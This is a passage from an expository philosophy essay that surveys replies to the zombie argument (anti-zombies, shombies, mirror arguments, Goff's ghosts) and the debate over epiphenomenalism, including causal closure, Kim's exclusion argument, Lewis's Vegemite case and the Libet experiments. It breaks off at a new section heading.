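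Balog had earlier imagined "Yogis", conscious people who can also recognize some of their brain states directly, without those states feeling like anything. She suggested that zombies might know their own brain states in the same way. Chalmers answers that a Yogi who entered a new brain state would learn only something trivial, such as "this sort of state is this sort of state". More generally, he says, the zombies we conceive of have much poorer inner lives than ours, and a being with an equally rich inner life of another kind would not be what we mean by a zombie.

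He seems right about what people imagine. But line 2 then depends on a judgement much like the original intuition about zombies. A physicalist who thinks phenomenal concepts produce the original intuition can say they produce this judgement too.

Balog instead accepts the conclusion of the dilemma. She points out that we can describe phenomenal concepts in two ways. If we describe them in terms of experience, as concepts that contain a feeling, we can explain Mary's knowledge, but physics does not explain why anyone has such concepts. If we describe them in neural terms, physics can explain them, but it is no longer clear why they give Mary knowledge of what red is like. Balog holds that both descriptions are of the same fact. Whether one fact makes another intelligible can depend on how we describe it, so the new gap between the descriptions does not show that there are two facts, just as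 the old gap between P and Q did not.

Chalmers anticipated a reply of this sort. He argues that if physicalists need phenomenal concepts to explain away a gap about phenomenal concepts, their explanation is circular. They would need an independent reason to think that a gap in understanding is compatible with physicalism, and if they had one, they would not need the theory of phenomenal concepts. Balog answers that she both denies Chalmers's principle that such gaps reveal gaps in the world and explains why it would seem true even if it were false. She thinks Chalmers's argument is also circular, because he relies on that principle to rule out her account.

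Balog calls the result a stalemate, and she and Chalmers disagree less than this exchange suggests. Chalmers says that the most reasonable response for a type B physicalist is to accept a gap between physics and phenomenal concepts, and that doing so does not refute type B physicalism. Balog does not claim to have refuted dualism. If both are right, phenomenal concepts show how physicalism could be true even though zombies are conceivable, but they give no one a reason to become a physicalist.

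Balog doubts that experiments could decide between the two positions, since both sides expect the same results. She thinks philosophers will have to compare them as whole theories, by how simple they are and how well they explain things like necessity, meaning and the effects that experiences seem to have on behavior.

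## Arguments that turn the zombie reasoning against itself

Some critics answer the zombie argument with another of the same form, which changes what we have to conceive of and reaches a conclusion dualists reject. If the new argument is as well supported as the original, the original gives nobody a reason to become a dualist.

### A purely physical twin

Peter Marton (1998) and Scott Sturgeon (2000) start from the conceivability of physicalism itself. Chalmers sets out their argument roughly as follows:

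1. It is conceivable that P necessitates Q.
2. If this is conceivable, it is possible.
3. If it is possible that P necessitates Q, then P does necessitate Q.
4. Therefore P necessitates Q, and physicalism is true.

Line 3 relies on S5, a standard system of modal logic in which whatever is necessary at one possible world is necessary at all of them. Chalmers can answer this argument as he answers Yablo's argument about a necessary god. One reply is to restrict the link between conceivability and possibility to statements about what a world contains, which would exclude line 1 because it is about what is necessary.

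Frankish (2007), in *The anti-zombie argument*, avoids this restriction by describing a creature instead. An anti-zombie has all our physical properties, no non-physical ones, and exactly the same experiences as us, and it lives in a purely physical universe. The cook's anti-zombie twin is made only of particles, and its hand hurts. If physicalism is true, the cook is an anti-zombie.

| | Zombie argument | Anti-zombie argument |
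|---|---|---|
| 1 | Zombies are conceivable. | Anti-zombies are conceivable. |
| 2 | If zombies are conceivable, they are possible. | If anti-zombies are conceivable, they are possible. |
| 3 | If zombies are possible, consciousness is not physical. | If anti-zombies are possible, consciousness is physical. |
| 4 | Therefore consciousness is not physical. | Therefore consciousness is physical. |

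The third line on the right relies on our world having the same physical facts as an anti-zombie world. Those facts necessitate consciousness in the anti-zombie world, so they necessitate it here too. A dualist might say that we also have a second, non-physical set of experiences exactly like the physical ones. Frankish replies that there is no reason to believe in the second set and that simplicity counts against it.

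Zombies and anti-zombies cannot both be possible. Suppose, to use Kripke's image, that God fixes the physical facts and then stops. The cook's hand either hurts in the resulting world or it doesn't. Frankish adds that Russellian monism does not avoid this conflict. A zombie might lack experience because something other than mass plays the role of mass. But someone who conceives of an anti-zombie supposes that the structure physics describes is enough for consciousness, whatever properties underlie that structure. Russellian monists therefore have to deny that anti-zombies in this sense are conceivable.

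Interactionists object to the anti-zombie argument for a different reason. They think the cook's pain moves the cook's body, so a purely physical copy would behave differently. The same objection applies to the zombie argument, but interactionists can repair that argument by starting from a world that looks like ours but in which physical causes have the effects that experience has here. If they can conceive of that world without consciousness, they can argue that consciousness is not physical there. Frankish points out that physicalists can repair the anti-zombie argument in the same way.

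### Brown's shombies

If zombies and anti-zombies are both conceivable, then something conceivable is impossible. Type B physicalists already believe this, and Frankish thinks it is the natural conclusion. A type A physicalist could instead keep the principle that whatever is conceivable is possible, deny that zombies are conceivable, and endorse the anti-zombie argument. Cortesi's *The Conceivability Wars* (2026) describes a further option, type B dualism, on which anti-zombies are conceivable but impossible. A type B dualist gives up the principle and needs other reasons for dualism.

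Richard Brown calls much the same creatures "shombies" but keeps the link between conceivability and possibility. In the blog post *The Conceivability of Shombies*, he objects to an earlier step, from "zombies seem conceivable to me" to "zombies are ideally conceivable". Shombies seem conceivable to him, but if he claimed they were ideally conceivable, dualists would accuse him of begging the question. At most one of zombies and shombies can be ideally conceivable, and he thinks we have no a priori way to tell which. He suspects that people's intuitions follow the theory they already accept.

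One reader of the post objected that shombies are harder to establish than zombies, just as it is harder to establish that all crows are black than to find one white crow. A single zombie world would show that zombies are possible, whereas shombies require that there be no zombie worlds. Brown replied that one need only conceive of a single world where consciousness is completely physical, and that the absence of zombie worlds then follows from further assumptions, such as that identities are necessary.

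Brown concludes that philosophers should put work on brain science and specific theories of consciousness ahead of a priori arguments. He points out that even if a perfect reasoner could deduce that water is H2O, people discovered it by experiment. But a naturalistic dualist expects the same brain scans as a physicalist, so new data could settle the dispute only by changing how we think about consciousness or matter, and Brown does not say how the data would do that.

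### Is Chalmers's reply even-handed?

Chalmers accepts that physicalism may be prima facie negatively conceivable, since nobody can rule it out at first sight. He denies that it is obviously conceivable in any stronger sense, because many people find it very hard to imagine that consciousness is a physical process. He does not use this difficulty as a premise against physicalism, and he thinks physicalists should not use the opposite claim as a premise for it. He holds that the link between conceivability and possibility is a priori. If it is, and zombies are conceivable, a perfect reasoner could rule physicalism out.

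Frankish objects that this only sets one intuition against another. A physicalist can argue just as well that the link is a priori and anti-zombies are conceivable, so a perfect reasoner could rule zombies out. If dualists may use the conceivability of zombies as a premise, it is unclear why physicalists may not use the conceivability of anti-zombies. It also doesn't matter whether zombies or anti-zombies are harder to imagine. It is much harder to imagine that Ronald Reagan and Freddie Mercury were the same person than that they were two people, but a priori reasoning can't rule out either.

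According to Frankish, dualists need a reason to think anti-zombies inconceivable that does not depend on the conceivability of zombies. The reason also must not be enough by itself to refute physicalism, because dualists would then no longer need the zombie argument. Frankish doubts that such a reason exists. The knowledge argument, for example, relies on the claim that nobody could deduce truths about experience from physical truths, which is close to saying that zombies are conceivable.

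Frankish is right that the bare intuitions are evenly matched. But anyone who accepts both the link and the conceivability of anti-zombies has to say that zombies are inconceivable, and so that a perfect reasoner could deduce the cook's pain from P. Chalmers gives a reason to doubt this, arguing that truths about structure and dynamics entail only more truths of that kind. To answer him, a physicalist needs an analysis of pain and not just the impression that anti-zombies make sense. Type B physicalists are in a better position, because they agree that no one could deduce the pain and can treat anti-zombies as evidence against the link.

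Cortesi finds the contest uneven for another reason. He defends phenomenal essentialism, the view that a person who thinks of an experience in terms of how it feels can thereby grasp what it essentially is. For a physicalist who accepts shombies and keeps the link, the cook's pain is just some arrangement of physical things. If the pain's whole essence is also how it feels, then some physical arrangements have an entirely phenomenal essence, which the cook can learn by introspection. Most physicalists would reject this, and Cortesi cites David Lewis's remark that making discoveries in neurophysiology cannot be so easy.

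So these physicalists have to deny phenomenal essentialism. Cortesi thinks this commits them to saying that something could hurt terribly without necessarily being pain. That seems too strong, because a physicalist can agree that whatever hurts is pain, so that hurting is part of pain's essence, and add that pain also has a physical nature that introspection does not reveal. Cortesi replies that the argument then applies to the way the pain appears, since an appearance has no hidden nature. A physicalist who thinks that appearances are brain states will say that they can have a hidden nature too.

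### Mirror arguments

Some philosophers define God as a being that exists necessarily. They argue that such a God is conceivable and therefore possible, and conclude that God exists. But a world without God also seems conceivable, and if that world is possible, there is no necessary God. In *The Inconceivable Popularity of Conceivability Arguments*, Campbell, Copeland and Deng hold that a similar "mirror argument" can be made against every argument of this form, including Descartes's argument for dualism, Kripke's argument against the identity theory and the zombie argument.

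Each original argument is meant to show that some hypothesis is impossible because a rival to it is conceivable. The mirror argument's premises are that the hypothesis is itself conceivable and that whatever is conceivable is possible. In the zombie case, the hypothesis is that a purely physical copy of our world contains all our experiences.

A dualist who rejects the second premise gives up the link the zombie argument needs. To reject the first, the dualist needs a reason to think the hypothesis is contradictory, but that reason would already refute physicalism, making the zombie argument unnecessary. Campbell and colleagues compare the dualist to a burglar who cannot open a latched window, so he breaks down the door, unlatches the window from inside, and goes back out to climb in through it.

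Chalmers's reply to Marton and Sturgeon suggests that dualists could escape the problem by saying that nobody knows whether the hypothesis is conceivable. Campbell and colleagues answer that uncertainty doesn't help. A dualist who is 70% confident that the hypothesis is contradictory should be 70% confident that the zombie argument is redundant and 30% confident that the mirror argument defeats it, which leaves no chance that the zombie argument helps the case for dualism.

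VandenHombergh reaches a similar dilemma without using S5 in *Inconceivable physicalism* (2017). Let *p* name a particular pattern of nociceptor firing and *q* a particular pain. If it is conceivable that *p* is *q*, and the link from conceivability to possibility holds, then *p* is *q* at some possible world, provided that each name's primary and secondary intensions coincide. Names are rigid, so *p* is also *q* in our world. The two-dimensional argument can therefore refute the identity theory only if that theory is inconceivable. VandenHombergh asks why a dualist would bother to argue against an inconceivable position.

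One possible answer is that the zombie argument is useful in the way a mathematical proof is. The denial of a theorem is contradictory, and so was never ideally conceivable, but the proof isn't redundant, because it is how people found this out. Similarly, physicalism might contain a contradiction that nobody has found directly, and the zombie argument might be the best evidence of it. The calculation with percentages leaves this out, because someone can be 70% confident that a contradiction exists without being 70% confident of having another way to prove it. But a proof needs premises with better support than the denial of its conclusion. If the only support for the first premise is that nobody can see a contradiction in zombies, then the mirror argument has equal support.

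Zemach (1994) defended Kripke against an earlier mirror argument by Bayne (1988). He argued that even if pain and C-fibre stimulation are different things, we can imagine them always occurring together, which in effect means imagining that they are identical. The identity could then be conceivable but impossible. Campbell and colleagues reply that two things can always occur together without being identical, so imagining the one is not imagining the other. They add that if Zemach said instead that people confuse constant co-occurrence with identity, this might explain why the identity seems conceivable, but it would not reveal a contradiction in it.

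### Zombies who argue for dualism

In *Conceivability, Possibility and the Mind-Body Problem* (1999), Katalin Balog asks what would happen if zombies used the zombie argument. If dualists are right, a zombie world is possible, and in that world Chalmers's zombie twin argues in the same words that materialism is false. But materialism is true there, since that world contains nothing non-physical, so the twin's valid argument must have a false premise. Balog argues that if our premises are true, the twin's are too, so one of ours must also be false. She rejects the premise that links conceivability to possibility.

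Chalmers replies that his argument has another, unstated premise, Q itself, such as the claim that someone is conscious. The twin is wrong when it says "someone is conscious". If zombies disagreed about whether consciousness exists, those who denied it would be right.

Whether this reply succeeds depends on what zombies mean by "conscious". If the word refers to whatever state normally causes people to use it, the twin's word refers to a brain state, and the twin's premise is true. Chalmers holds instead that experience helps determine the content of our thoughts about it, so a zombie cannot have those thoughts. A physicalist who explains reference by causes has no reason to accept this. Much the same disagreement arises over whether Mary's zombie twin would learn as much as Mary does.

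### A concept with a condition built in

John Hawthorne, David Braddon-Mitchell and Robert Stalnaker independently proposed another explanation of why zombies seem conceivable. On their conditional analysis, what "consciousness" refers to depends on what our world contains. The word refers to non-physical properties of the right sort if our world contains them, and to suitable physical properties if our world contains only physical ones.

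Nobody can rule out a priori that our world contains the non-physical properties that dualists posit. If it does, zombies are possible, so it is conceivable that zombies are possible. But if our world is purely physical, "consciousness" refers to something physical, and zombies are impossible. People in a purely physical world can therefore still have the intuition that zombies are possible.

Chalmers answers that this changes the premise. The analysis shows that zombies are "meta-conceivable", meaning it is conceivable that they are possible. The premise of the zombie argument is that zombies are conceivable, meaning nobody can rule out a priori that our own world has the physical facts without the experience. Braddon-Mitchell accepts the distinction and denies that zombies are conceivable in the second sense. He thinks they only seem conceivable because people confuse the two claims.

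In Braddon-Mitchell's thought experiment, a reliable oracle tells us that our world is purely physical. We would then conclude that consciousness is physical, not that we had never been conscious. He takes this to show that the concept of consciousness itself lets us infer Q from P, once we add that P is the whole truth about the world.

Torin Alter agrees that we would react this way but thinks the reaction depends on experience. We are more certain that we are conscious than of any philosophical theory, and we plausibly know it by being conscious, not a priori. Suppose the oracle told the cook that everything in the kitchen came from one shop. The cook would conclude that the stove came from there, but only because the cook can see that there is a stove. Chalmers accepts Alter's point and adds that Mary could be told everything in P, and told that P is the whole truth, and still be unable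 to work out what red looks like.

Raamy Majeed defends the analysis against both of them, arguing that there are two ways to use it against the zombie argument and that people have misunderstood how to apply it. Still, Alter's explanation removes the support that the oracle seemed to provide. Without that support, the conditional analysis describes a concept of consciousness that we might have, and its defenders need another reason to think that we do have it.

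### Goff's ghosts

Dualists can also reuse the form of the argument. In *A priori physicalism, lonely ghosts and cartesian doubt*, Goff replaces zombies with ghosts. A ghost in his sense has all the experiences of some human being, but its nature consists entirely of consciousness. The cook's ghost feels the burn but has no hand or brain. Goff uses ghosts against physicalism, arguing that they have several advantages over zombies and that their conceivability is inconsistent with two kinds of a priori physicalism, including analytic functionalism. Weir uses such creatures to argue for souls.

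Analytic functionalists define pain by its causal role, but a ghost has no tissue to damage and nothing to pull away. If a ghost in pain is conceivable, that causal role cannot be what "pain" means. This conclusion is about a concept, so it does not require the disputed step from conceivability to possibility. Ghosts may also be easier to conceive of than zombies, because the description of a zombie includes the enormous description P, which might hide a contradiction, while the description of a ghost contains no physics. Descartes imagined something similar when he supposed that he might have no body but remained certain that he was thinking.

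The conceivability of ghosts, or minds without bodies, counts against the identity theory only if whatever is conceivable is also possible. If a ghost could be in pain, pain could exist without C-fibre stimulation, so the two would not be identical. But other physicalists can accept that ghosts are possible, because physicalism is a claim only about our world.

An analytic functionalist can reply that the pain of the cook's ghost still plays part of the causal role, because it makes the ghost think "this hurts" and wish the pain would stop. To avoid this reply, a dualist has to imagine a ghost that has the pain without those thoughts and wishes, and it is less obvious that anyone can conceive of that.

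## Epiphenomenalism and the arguments for it

Suppose the dualists are right and the cook's pain is not physical. Epiphenomenalists hold that when the cook puts the burned hand under cold water, events in the brain cause both the pain and the movement, and the pain itself has no physical effects. This contradicts what seems obvious, that the cook moves the hand because of the pain.

*Rejecting Epiphobia*, by Baysan, distinguishes eight versions of epiphenomenalism, based on three choices. The view can cover all mental states or only some, it can deny them all effects or only physical ones, and it can deny that they are causes at all or only that they are causes because of their mental properties. Jackson's 1982 version covered only qualia and allowed them to affect other mental states. On another version, the cook's pain causes the cook to reach for the tap, but its painfulness plays no part,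 just as a red brick can break a window without its colour making any difference.

Limiting epiphenomenalism to sensations is difficult. If the pain causes the cook to believe "I am in pain", and the belief causes the cook to say so, then the pain has a physical effect. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epiphenomenalism* (1999) points out that an epiphenomenalist about pain must therefore deny either that pain causes this belief or that the belief has physical effects.

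William Robinson, one of the few philosophers who defend epiphenomenalism today, extends it to beliefs and desires, but for a different reason. In the précis of his book *Epiphenomenal Mind*, he argues that no state of one part of a brain could be a belief, because what that part does depends on its connections to all the rest. Beliefs and desires must therefore be states of the whole brain. Since a whole brain cannot interact with itself, they do not combine to produce behaviour as people usually suppose.

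### Huxley's whistle and James's word

In 1755, before epiphenomenalism had its name, the Swiss naturalist Charles Bonnet suggested that the soul might be a mere spectator of its body's movements. In the best-known statement of the view, *On the Hypothesis that Animals Are Automata, and Its History*, Huxley (1874) compared the consciousness of animals to the steam whistle of a locomotive, which accompanies the engine's work but does not influence its machinery. He thought the same was true of people, and that the feeling of willing an act is only a sign of the brain state that causes the act. He still called people free, because they can often do what they want, just as a greyhound off its leash is free to chase a hare.

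Huxley relied partly on frogs that could still swim after losing the front part of the brain, and partly on a French soldier with a head wound. The soldier sometimes fell into a state in which he did not react to pins or electric shocks. In this state he once wrote a letter to his general. A doctor kept pulling away the top sheet, until the soldier signed a page that was otherwise blank. He then acted as if he were rereading the letter, and wrote corrections where the missing words would have been.

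Huxley admitted that nobody could prove the soldier was unconscious. Even if he was unconscious, the case would show only that people can do some complicated things without consciousness. Consciousness might still do something when it is present. William James added in *The Principles of Psychology* (1890) that the comparison with frogs works in both directions, since some physiologists started from the intelligent behaviour of conscious brains and inferred that a frog's spinal cord must be dimly conscious too.

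James opposed the view but gave it some of its best-known images. In *Are We Automata?* (1879), he compared feeling to a shadow that accompanies a traveller without affecting his steps. In 1890 he wrote that the theory would make the mind an "epiphenomenon", an inert spectator. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports no earlier use of the term for this view and suggests that it came from medicine, where an epiphenomenon is a symptom that accompanies a disease but does not contribute to its course. The word does not appear in Huxley's essay, though later writers credited him with it.

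James credited Shadworth Hodgson with taking the decisive step toward epiphenomenalism in 1870. Hodgson compared feelings to the colours on a mosaic, whose stones hold one another in place whatever their colours. He also concluded that feelings cannot cause each other. On his view, when good news seems to cause joy, the brain event behind our awareness of the news causes the brain event behind the joy.

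### Four claims that cannot all be true

The main modern argument for epiphenomenalism starts from four claims:

1. Experiences are not physical.
2. Experiences regularly have physical effects.
3. Every physical event that has a sufficient cause at some time has a sufficient physical cause at that time.
4. Physical events that already have a sufficient physical cause do not regularly have a separate, non-physical cause as well.

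The pain is a cause of the cook's arm moving towards the tap, by claim 2, and something physical is enough to cause that movement, by claim 3. The pain is not that physical cause or any part of it, by claim 1, so the movement has a second, non-physical cause. The same holds for everything people do because of how they feel, which contradicts claim 4.

Claim 3 is causal closure with the words "at that time" added, as in Baysan's version. Without them, a dualist could accept the claim and still say that a brain event causes the pain and the pain then causes the movement, since the earlier brain event would be a sufficient physical cause of the movement. The stronger claim requires a sufficient physical cause at the moment when the pain is supposed to act.

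| View | Rejected claim | Why the cook's arm moves |
|---|---|---|
| Physicalism | 1 | The pain causes it, and the pain is physical. |
| Epiphenomenalism | 2 | Brain events cause it, and they also cause the pain. |
| Interactionism | 3 | The pain causes it, and the physical causes would not be enough alone. |
| Overdetermination (type O) | 4 | The pain causes it, and so do brain events that would be enough alone. |

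The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mental Causation* (2003) describes two arguments for closure. The first appeals to the conservation of energy, since a non-physical pain that moved matter would seem to add energy to the brain. But the conservation laws do not specify what kinds of energy exist, so a special mental energy would break no law as long as the total stayed the same. The second is the "no-gap" argument. Physicists and neurophysiologists have explained many kinds of event without needing a distinctively mental cause. Their explanations still have gaps, but supporters of closure think it very unlikely that filling them will require one. This is a good inductive argument, though it cannot rule out finding a mental cause in the parts of the brain that scientists understand least.

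Most philosophers accept claim 4 because it would be an extraordinary coincidence if every action had two independent causes. Eugene Mills disagrees and thinks overdetermination is the dualist's most plausible option. To defend it, a dualist has to say that the arm would have moved if the pain had occurred without the brain event, and also if the brain event had occurred without the pain. The second of these is what people find hard to accept about epiphenomenalism. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy observes that if physical causes are always enough, nobody could ever have a reason to add the pain to an explanation of behaviour.

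The argument leads to epiphenomenalism only for someone who already accepts claim 1. Papineau, a physicalist, uses the same inconsistency to argue against dualism. The choice between epiphenomenalism and physicalism therefore depends on whether a person is more confident that experiences are non-physical or that they have effects.

### Robinson's positive case

Robinson (2003), in *Epiphenomenalism, Naturally*, argues that epiphenomenalism, which critics often call a last resort, follows from claims that people who know some neuroscience already find plausible. Muscles contract because motor neurons release chemicals, and those neurons fire because ions cross their membranes through gates that open only under particular conditions. Robinson finds it unbelievable that the causes of our actions could bypass such an elaborate mechanism. He then considers the pink afterimage that people see on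 a wall after staring at something green. Nothing on the wall is pink, and pink does not seem to be the same property as a ratio of firing rates in the brain. If neither the afterimage nor a pain is neural, and neurons are enough to cause every action, there is no action left for either to cause.

Robinson adds an argument that goes back to the psychologist Wilhelm Wundt. A few pages could fully describe two seconds of experience, but even a short report of that experience requires millions of synaptic events. Robinson doubts that such a simple experience could determine such complex brain activity. This is the weakest part of his case. One keystroke can start a long computer program because the complexity comes from the machine, and an interactionist can say that a simple pain likewise acts on an already complex brain.

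### One cause with two effects

Let P1 be an event in the cook's brain that occurs when the signals from the hand arrive, M the pain, and P2 the next brain event on the way to moving the arm. Two accounts of the causes are:

- Interactionism: P1 causes M, M causes P2, and P2 leads to the movement.
- Epiphenomenalism: P1 causes both M and P2, and P2 leads to the movement.

On the second account, M and P2 have a common cause, P1. Pain regularly precedes the movement without causing it, just as a falling barometer precedes a storm without causing it, because a drop in air pressure causes both. The epiphenomenalist can even agree that the cook's arm would not have moved if the cook had not been in pain. Under our laws of nature, the pain would have been absent only if P1 had been absent, and then P2 would not have occurred either.

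The reflex at the stove has this structure, since the heat causes both the withdrawal and the later pain. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy says, this shows that withdrawal does not require pain, but it does not show that pain never causes a movement. The epiphenomenalist claims that the slower movement towards the tap has the same structure, although this time the pain comes first. The evidence for that further claim is causal closure, since the reflex provides no evidence about slower actions.

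Scientists can often test for a common cause. Larry Shapiro and Elliott Sober give the example of mice, whose tails are about as long as their parents' tails. If someone cuts the parents' tails, their genes stay the same and the offspring grow tails of the usual length, so the genes are responsible. To run the same test on pain, someone would have to remove M and leave P1 unchanged. If psychophysical laws connect the two, nobody can do this. The epiphenomenalist predicts that if someone could, P2 would still follow, and the cook would become a partial zombie who reaches for the tap without feeling pain.

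### Davidson's anomalous monism

Physicalists reject claim 1, so the argument might seem not to concern them. But many physicalists think that mental properties are distinct from physical ones, and they have a similar problem. It arose first for Donald Davidson's anomalous monism. Davidson, in *Mental Events* (1970), started from three principles that seem to conflict:

1. Some mental events cause or are caused by physical events.
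2. Events related as cause and effect fall under strict laws.
3. There are no strict laws by which anyone could predict or explain mental events.

Suppose the cook's decision to use cold water causes the arm to move. The second principle implies that a strict law covers the two events. The third implies that this law cannot cover the decision under a mental description, so it must cover it under a physical one. The decision therefore has a physical description, which for Davidson makes it a physical event. The principles are consistent because causation holds between events however they are described, while a law covers events only under certain descriptions.

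Many critics replied that, on this view, the decision is a cause, but the fact that it is a decision makes no difference to what it causes. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epiphenomenalism* illustrates the objection with an example based on Fred Dretske's. A soprano sings the word "freedom" on a high C and shatters a window. Her singing breaks the glass because of its pitch, not because of the word's meaning. If all strict laws are physical, mental properties seem to be as causally irrelevant as that meaning. Philosophers call this view "property epiphenomenalism", as opposed to Huxley's "event epiphenomenalism", on which mental events cause nothing.

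According to Baysan, Davidson answered in 1993 that events, not properties, have causes and effects, and that it makes no literal sense to say an event causes something by virtue of a mental property. This is hard to accept, because when a soprano's singing breaks a window, it makes sense to ask whether the pitch or the meaning broke it. An experimenter could find out by having her sing a different word on the same note.

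### Kim's exclusion argument

Jaegwon Kim developed a more general argument against physicalists who distinguish mental from physical properties. Suppose the cook's pain, M, causes a fear of stoves, M*. The argument, as the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy presents it, has two stages. The first is:

1. M* has a physical basis, P*, whose occurrence is enough for M* to occur.
2. So M can cause M* only by causing P*.

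The second stage argues that M cannot cause P*:

3. P* has a sufficient physical cause, P.
4. M is not identical to P.
5. P* does not have two separate sufficient causes.
6. Therefore M does not cause P*, and so it does not cause M* either.

Kim concluded that mental properties can have effects only if they are identical to physical properties or reducible to them. He did not want to defend epiphenomenalism.

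A physicalist can reply that M and P are too closely connected to be two separate causes. Karen Bennett points to the usual example of overdetermination, in which two shooters fire at once and either shot would have been enough to kill. We can ask what would have happened if only the first had fired. But if P necessitates M, it makes no sense to ask what P would have done without M. Kevin Morris objects that this shows only that pain and neurons differ from two shooters, not how pain causes anything. Property dualists cannot use this reply anyway, because they think P could have occurred without M.

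### Other accounts of causation

Some philosophers think Kim relied on the wrong account of causation. James Woodward holds, roughly, that one thing causes another if intervening to change the first would change the second. Relieving the cook's pain would change what the cook does, so the pain counts as a cause, whatever role the neurons play. Epiphenomenalists can accept that pain is a cause in this sense and still say that brain events produce all the behaviour. The disagreement is then about whether causation involves anything more than such patterns of change.

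Shapiro and Sober argue that Kim's opponents should not have to show that a belief or pain has effects beyond those of the underlying brain state. Cutting off a mouse's tail leaves its genes unchanged, so it makes sense to ask what the tail contributes by itself. But if a brain state realizes a belief or is identical to a pain, nobody could remove the belief or pain while leaving that brain state unchanged, so they consider the demand for an additional effect incoherent. They may be right, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that removing a reason to deny that mental properties have effects does not provide a reason to think they do.

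Sydney Shoemaker's subset view is meant to supply one. Suppose pain in humans and pain in octopuses have different neural realizers, meaning the states that make up the pain in each. Each realizer has many causal powers, such as producing a certain pattern on a scanner. Pain has only some of these powers, such as making its owner protect an injury. If so, pain and its realizer don't compete to cause the movement, just as a whole doesn't compete with one of its parts. In Jessica Wilson's version, only one power is at work when the cook's arm moves, and it belongs to both the pain and its realizer. Kim objected that the view assumes, rather than shows, that mental properties have causal powers at all.

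### Why sensations are harder than beliefs

These replies work best for beliefs and desires. Robinson compares a belief to a pump. An engineer could explain how a particular pump moves water by describing its parts, without mentioning that it is a pump. Pumps still move water, because being a pump is just having parts that do this job. If having a belief is similarly a matter of how the brain's parts are organized, materialists have no reason to worry that beliefs do nothing.

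It is less plausible that the painfulness of a burn is just a matter of organization. If pain is nothing more than a set of causal powers, as the subset view holds, then anything with those powers is in pain. A dualist will deny that consequence for the same reasons as before, and can add that the set of powers leaves out the painfulness.

A type B physicalist can answer that painfulness is a neural property, so it has all the effects of that property. If the identity is true, this fully answers the exclusion argument. But it does not help anyone understand how painfulness makes a difference. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that neural properties would still fully explain the cook's behaviour, and that an unexplained link between them and painfulness would add nothing to that explanation.

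### Lewis and the taste of Vegemite

David Lewis argued in 1988 that anyone who accepts the usual moral of the Mary story is committed to a form of epiphenomenalism. Suppose that tasting Vegemite, a salty yeast spread, gives people phenomenal information, which no amount of physical information includes. Suppose also that tasters grimace, and that the taste could be either V1 or V2. All the physical information fits the hypothesis that the taste is V1 and one law connects V1 with grimacing, but it fits equally well the hypothesis that the taste is V2 and another law connects V2 with grimacing. So it makes no physical difference whether the taste is V1 or V2.

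Lewis thought that if there were phenomenal information, epiphenomenalism would follow, even if experiences were physical events or moved matter in violation of physical laws. He assumed that epiphenomenalism is false and concluded that there is no phenomenal information. On his view, Mary gains only abilities.

However, the argument does not show that V1 is idle if it is the actual taste. V1 might cause the grimace in our world, even though V2 would have caused the same grimace under other laws and we could not tell from the grimace alone which taste caused it.

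Lewis's reasoning may also prove too much. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes how the philosopher Denis Robinson extends it to quarks. Suppose quarks have an intrinsic property, and physics describes only how quarks are related to other things. A different intrinsic property, with different laws, could have fitted the same physics. By Lewis's reasoning, the property quarks actually have makes no difference to anything physical. A physicalist who uses the Vegemite argument against dualists therefore has to deny that quarks have intrinsic properties, accept that these properties have no effects, or explain why the two cases differ.

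### Timing the urge to move

Some psychologists, including Daniel Wegner, think experiments support epiphenomenalism, at least about conscious will. In the best-known experiment, Benjamin Libet and his colleagues (1983) asked people to press a button whenever they felt like it. The participants watched a dot circling a clock face and reported where it had been when they first felt the urge to press. Electrodes on the scalp recorded the readiness potential, a build-up of electrical activity that precedes voluntary movements.

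According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the build-up began on average about 500 milliseconds before the press, and people reported the urge about 200 milliseconds before it. This order does not show that the urge contributed nothing, because the brain activity would also come first if it caused the urge and the urge caused the press. Many readers nonetheless concluded that the brain had already started the movement and the conscious urge came too late to contribute. Libet himself thought people could use the time between the urge and the press to veto the movement.

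Later studies found earlier signs of a decision. Chun Siong Soon and colleagues (2008) scanned people's brains while they chose freely between a left and a right button. The researchers could predict the choice with roughly 60% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing, from brain activity up to about ten seconds before the reported decision. This activity may reflect a slight leaning towards one button, which a person could still go against.

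Aaron Schurger and colleagues (2012) questioned whether the readiness potential is a sign of a decision. In their model, brain activity drifts up and down at random, and a person with no reason to move at any particular moment moves when the activity crosses a threshold. Researchers measure the readiness potential by averaging many recordings aligned to the moment of movement. Because activity has usually drifted upwards just before it crosses the threshold, the average shows a steady build-up, even if no decision was under way when the build-up began. In the model, the decision occurs only at the crossing, which is much closer to the time when people report the urge to move. To test the model, Schurger's team interrupted people with unpredictable sounds and asked them to respond at once. A similar build-up preceded the fastest responses, although people could not have been preparing for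 a sound they did not expect.

Even if Schurger is wrong and the brain decides before the person feels any urge, experience could still have effects. The participants had no reason to press at one moment rather than another, unlike someone who weighs up a job offer or runs cold water over a burn. The experiments also concern only the urge to move, and Libet could time it only because people told him when they felt it. His results leave open whether the urge helped to cause those reports. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the dualists E. J. Lowe and Sophie Gibb have used Libet's work to support their accounts of how the mind affects the body.

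## Objections to epiphenomenalism and the replies

Most recent writers treat epiphenomenalism as a result to avoid. The objection that has probably persuaded the most people is that epiphenomenalism denies something that seems obvious, for example that a cook with a burned hand reaches for the tap because the hand hurts.

### Common sense and other minds

Epiphenomenalists reply that what causes what is never simply obvious. In an animated cartoon, one figure seems to knock another over, but neither drawing affects the other. If a brain event causes both a cook's pain and the cook's movement, the cook, who knows nothing about that event, will naturally assume that the pain caused the movement. Some critics add that the cook could then no longer regard the movement as the cook's own action. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy answers that the brain is in different states when a person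 moves an arm and when something else moves it, and that these states can cause different experiences. Such replies explain why epiphenomenalism would seem false even if it were true, but they are not evidence that it is true.

Another objection is that we seem to infer other people's pain from its effects, such as a cry, and this inference fails if pain never causes a cry. Epiphenomenalists can reply that we can infer pain from its causes instead. Other people's bodies are very much like one's own, so burns and cuts that hurt oneself probably hurt them too. This may even be the safer inference, because very similar effects sometimes have quite different causes. It helps less with an octopus, whose nervous system is unlike ours. Keith Campbell accepted some scepticism about other minds and counted it in epiphenomenalism's favour, because he thought we really are ignorant of them. But the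 inference from causes also depends on people knowing when they themselves are in pain, and critics argue that an epiphenomenalist cannot claim to know even that.

### Knowing one's own pain

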